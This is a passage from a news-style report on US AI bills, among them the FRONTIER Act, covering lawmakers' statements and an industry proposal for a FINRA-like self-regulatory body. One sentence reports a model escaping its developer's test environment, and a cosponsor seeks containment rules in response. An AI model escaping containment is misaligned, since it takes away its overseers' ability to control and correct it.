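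The sponsors of both bills talked more about OpenAI. Warner said in a Senate speech that the worst national security failures often come when officials recognize a threat but wait for a crisis, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). Two days later, he cited the Hugging Face intrusion to reporters as an example. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited a model's escape from its developer's test environment that week.

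Another cosponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models because of the same incident. He was also pushing for the committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

Some of the largest AI companies have proposed that the industry regulate itself through a body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. King & Spalding cited reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed the idea with the companies. If Congress does not pass the two bills before its term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
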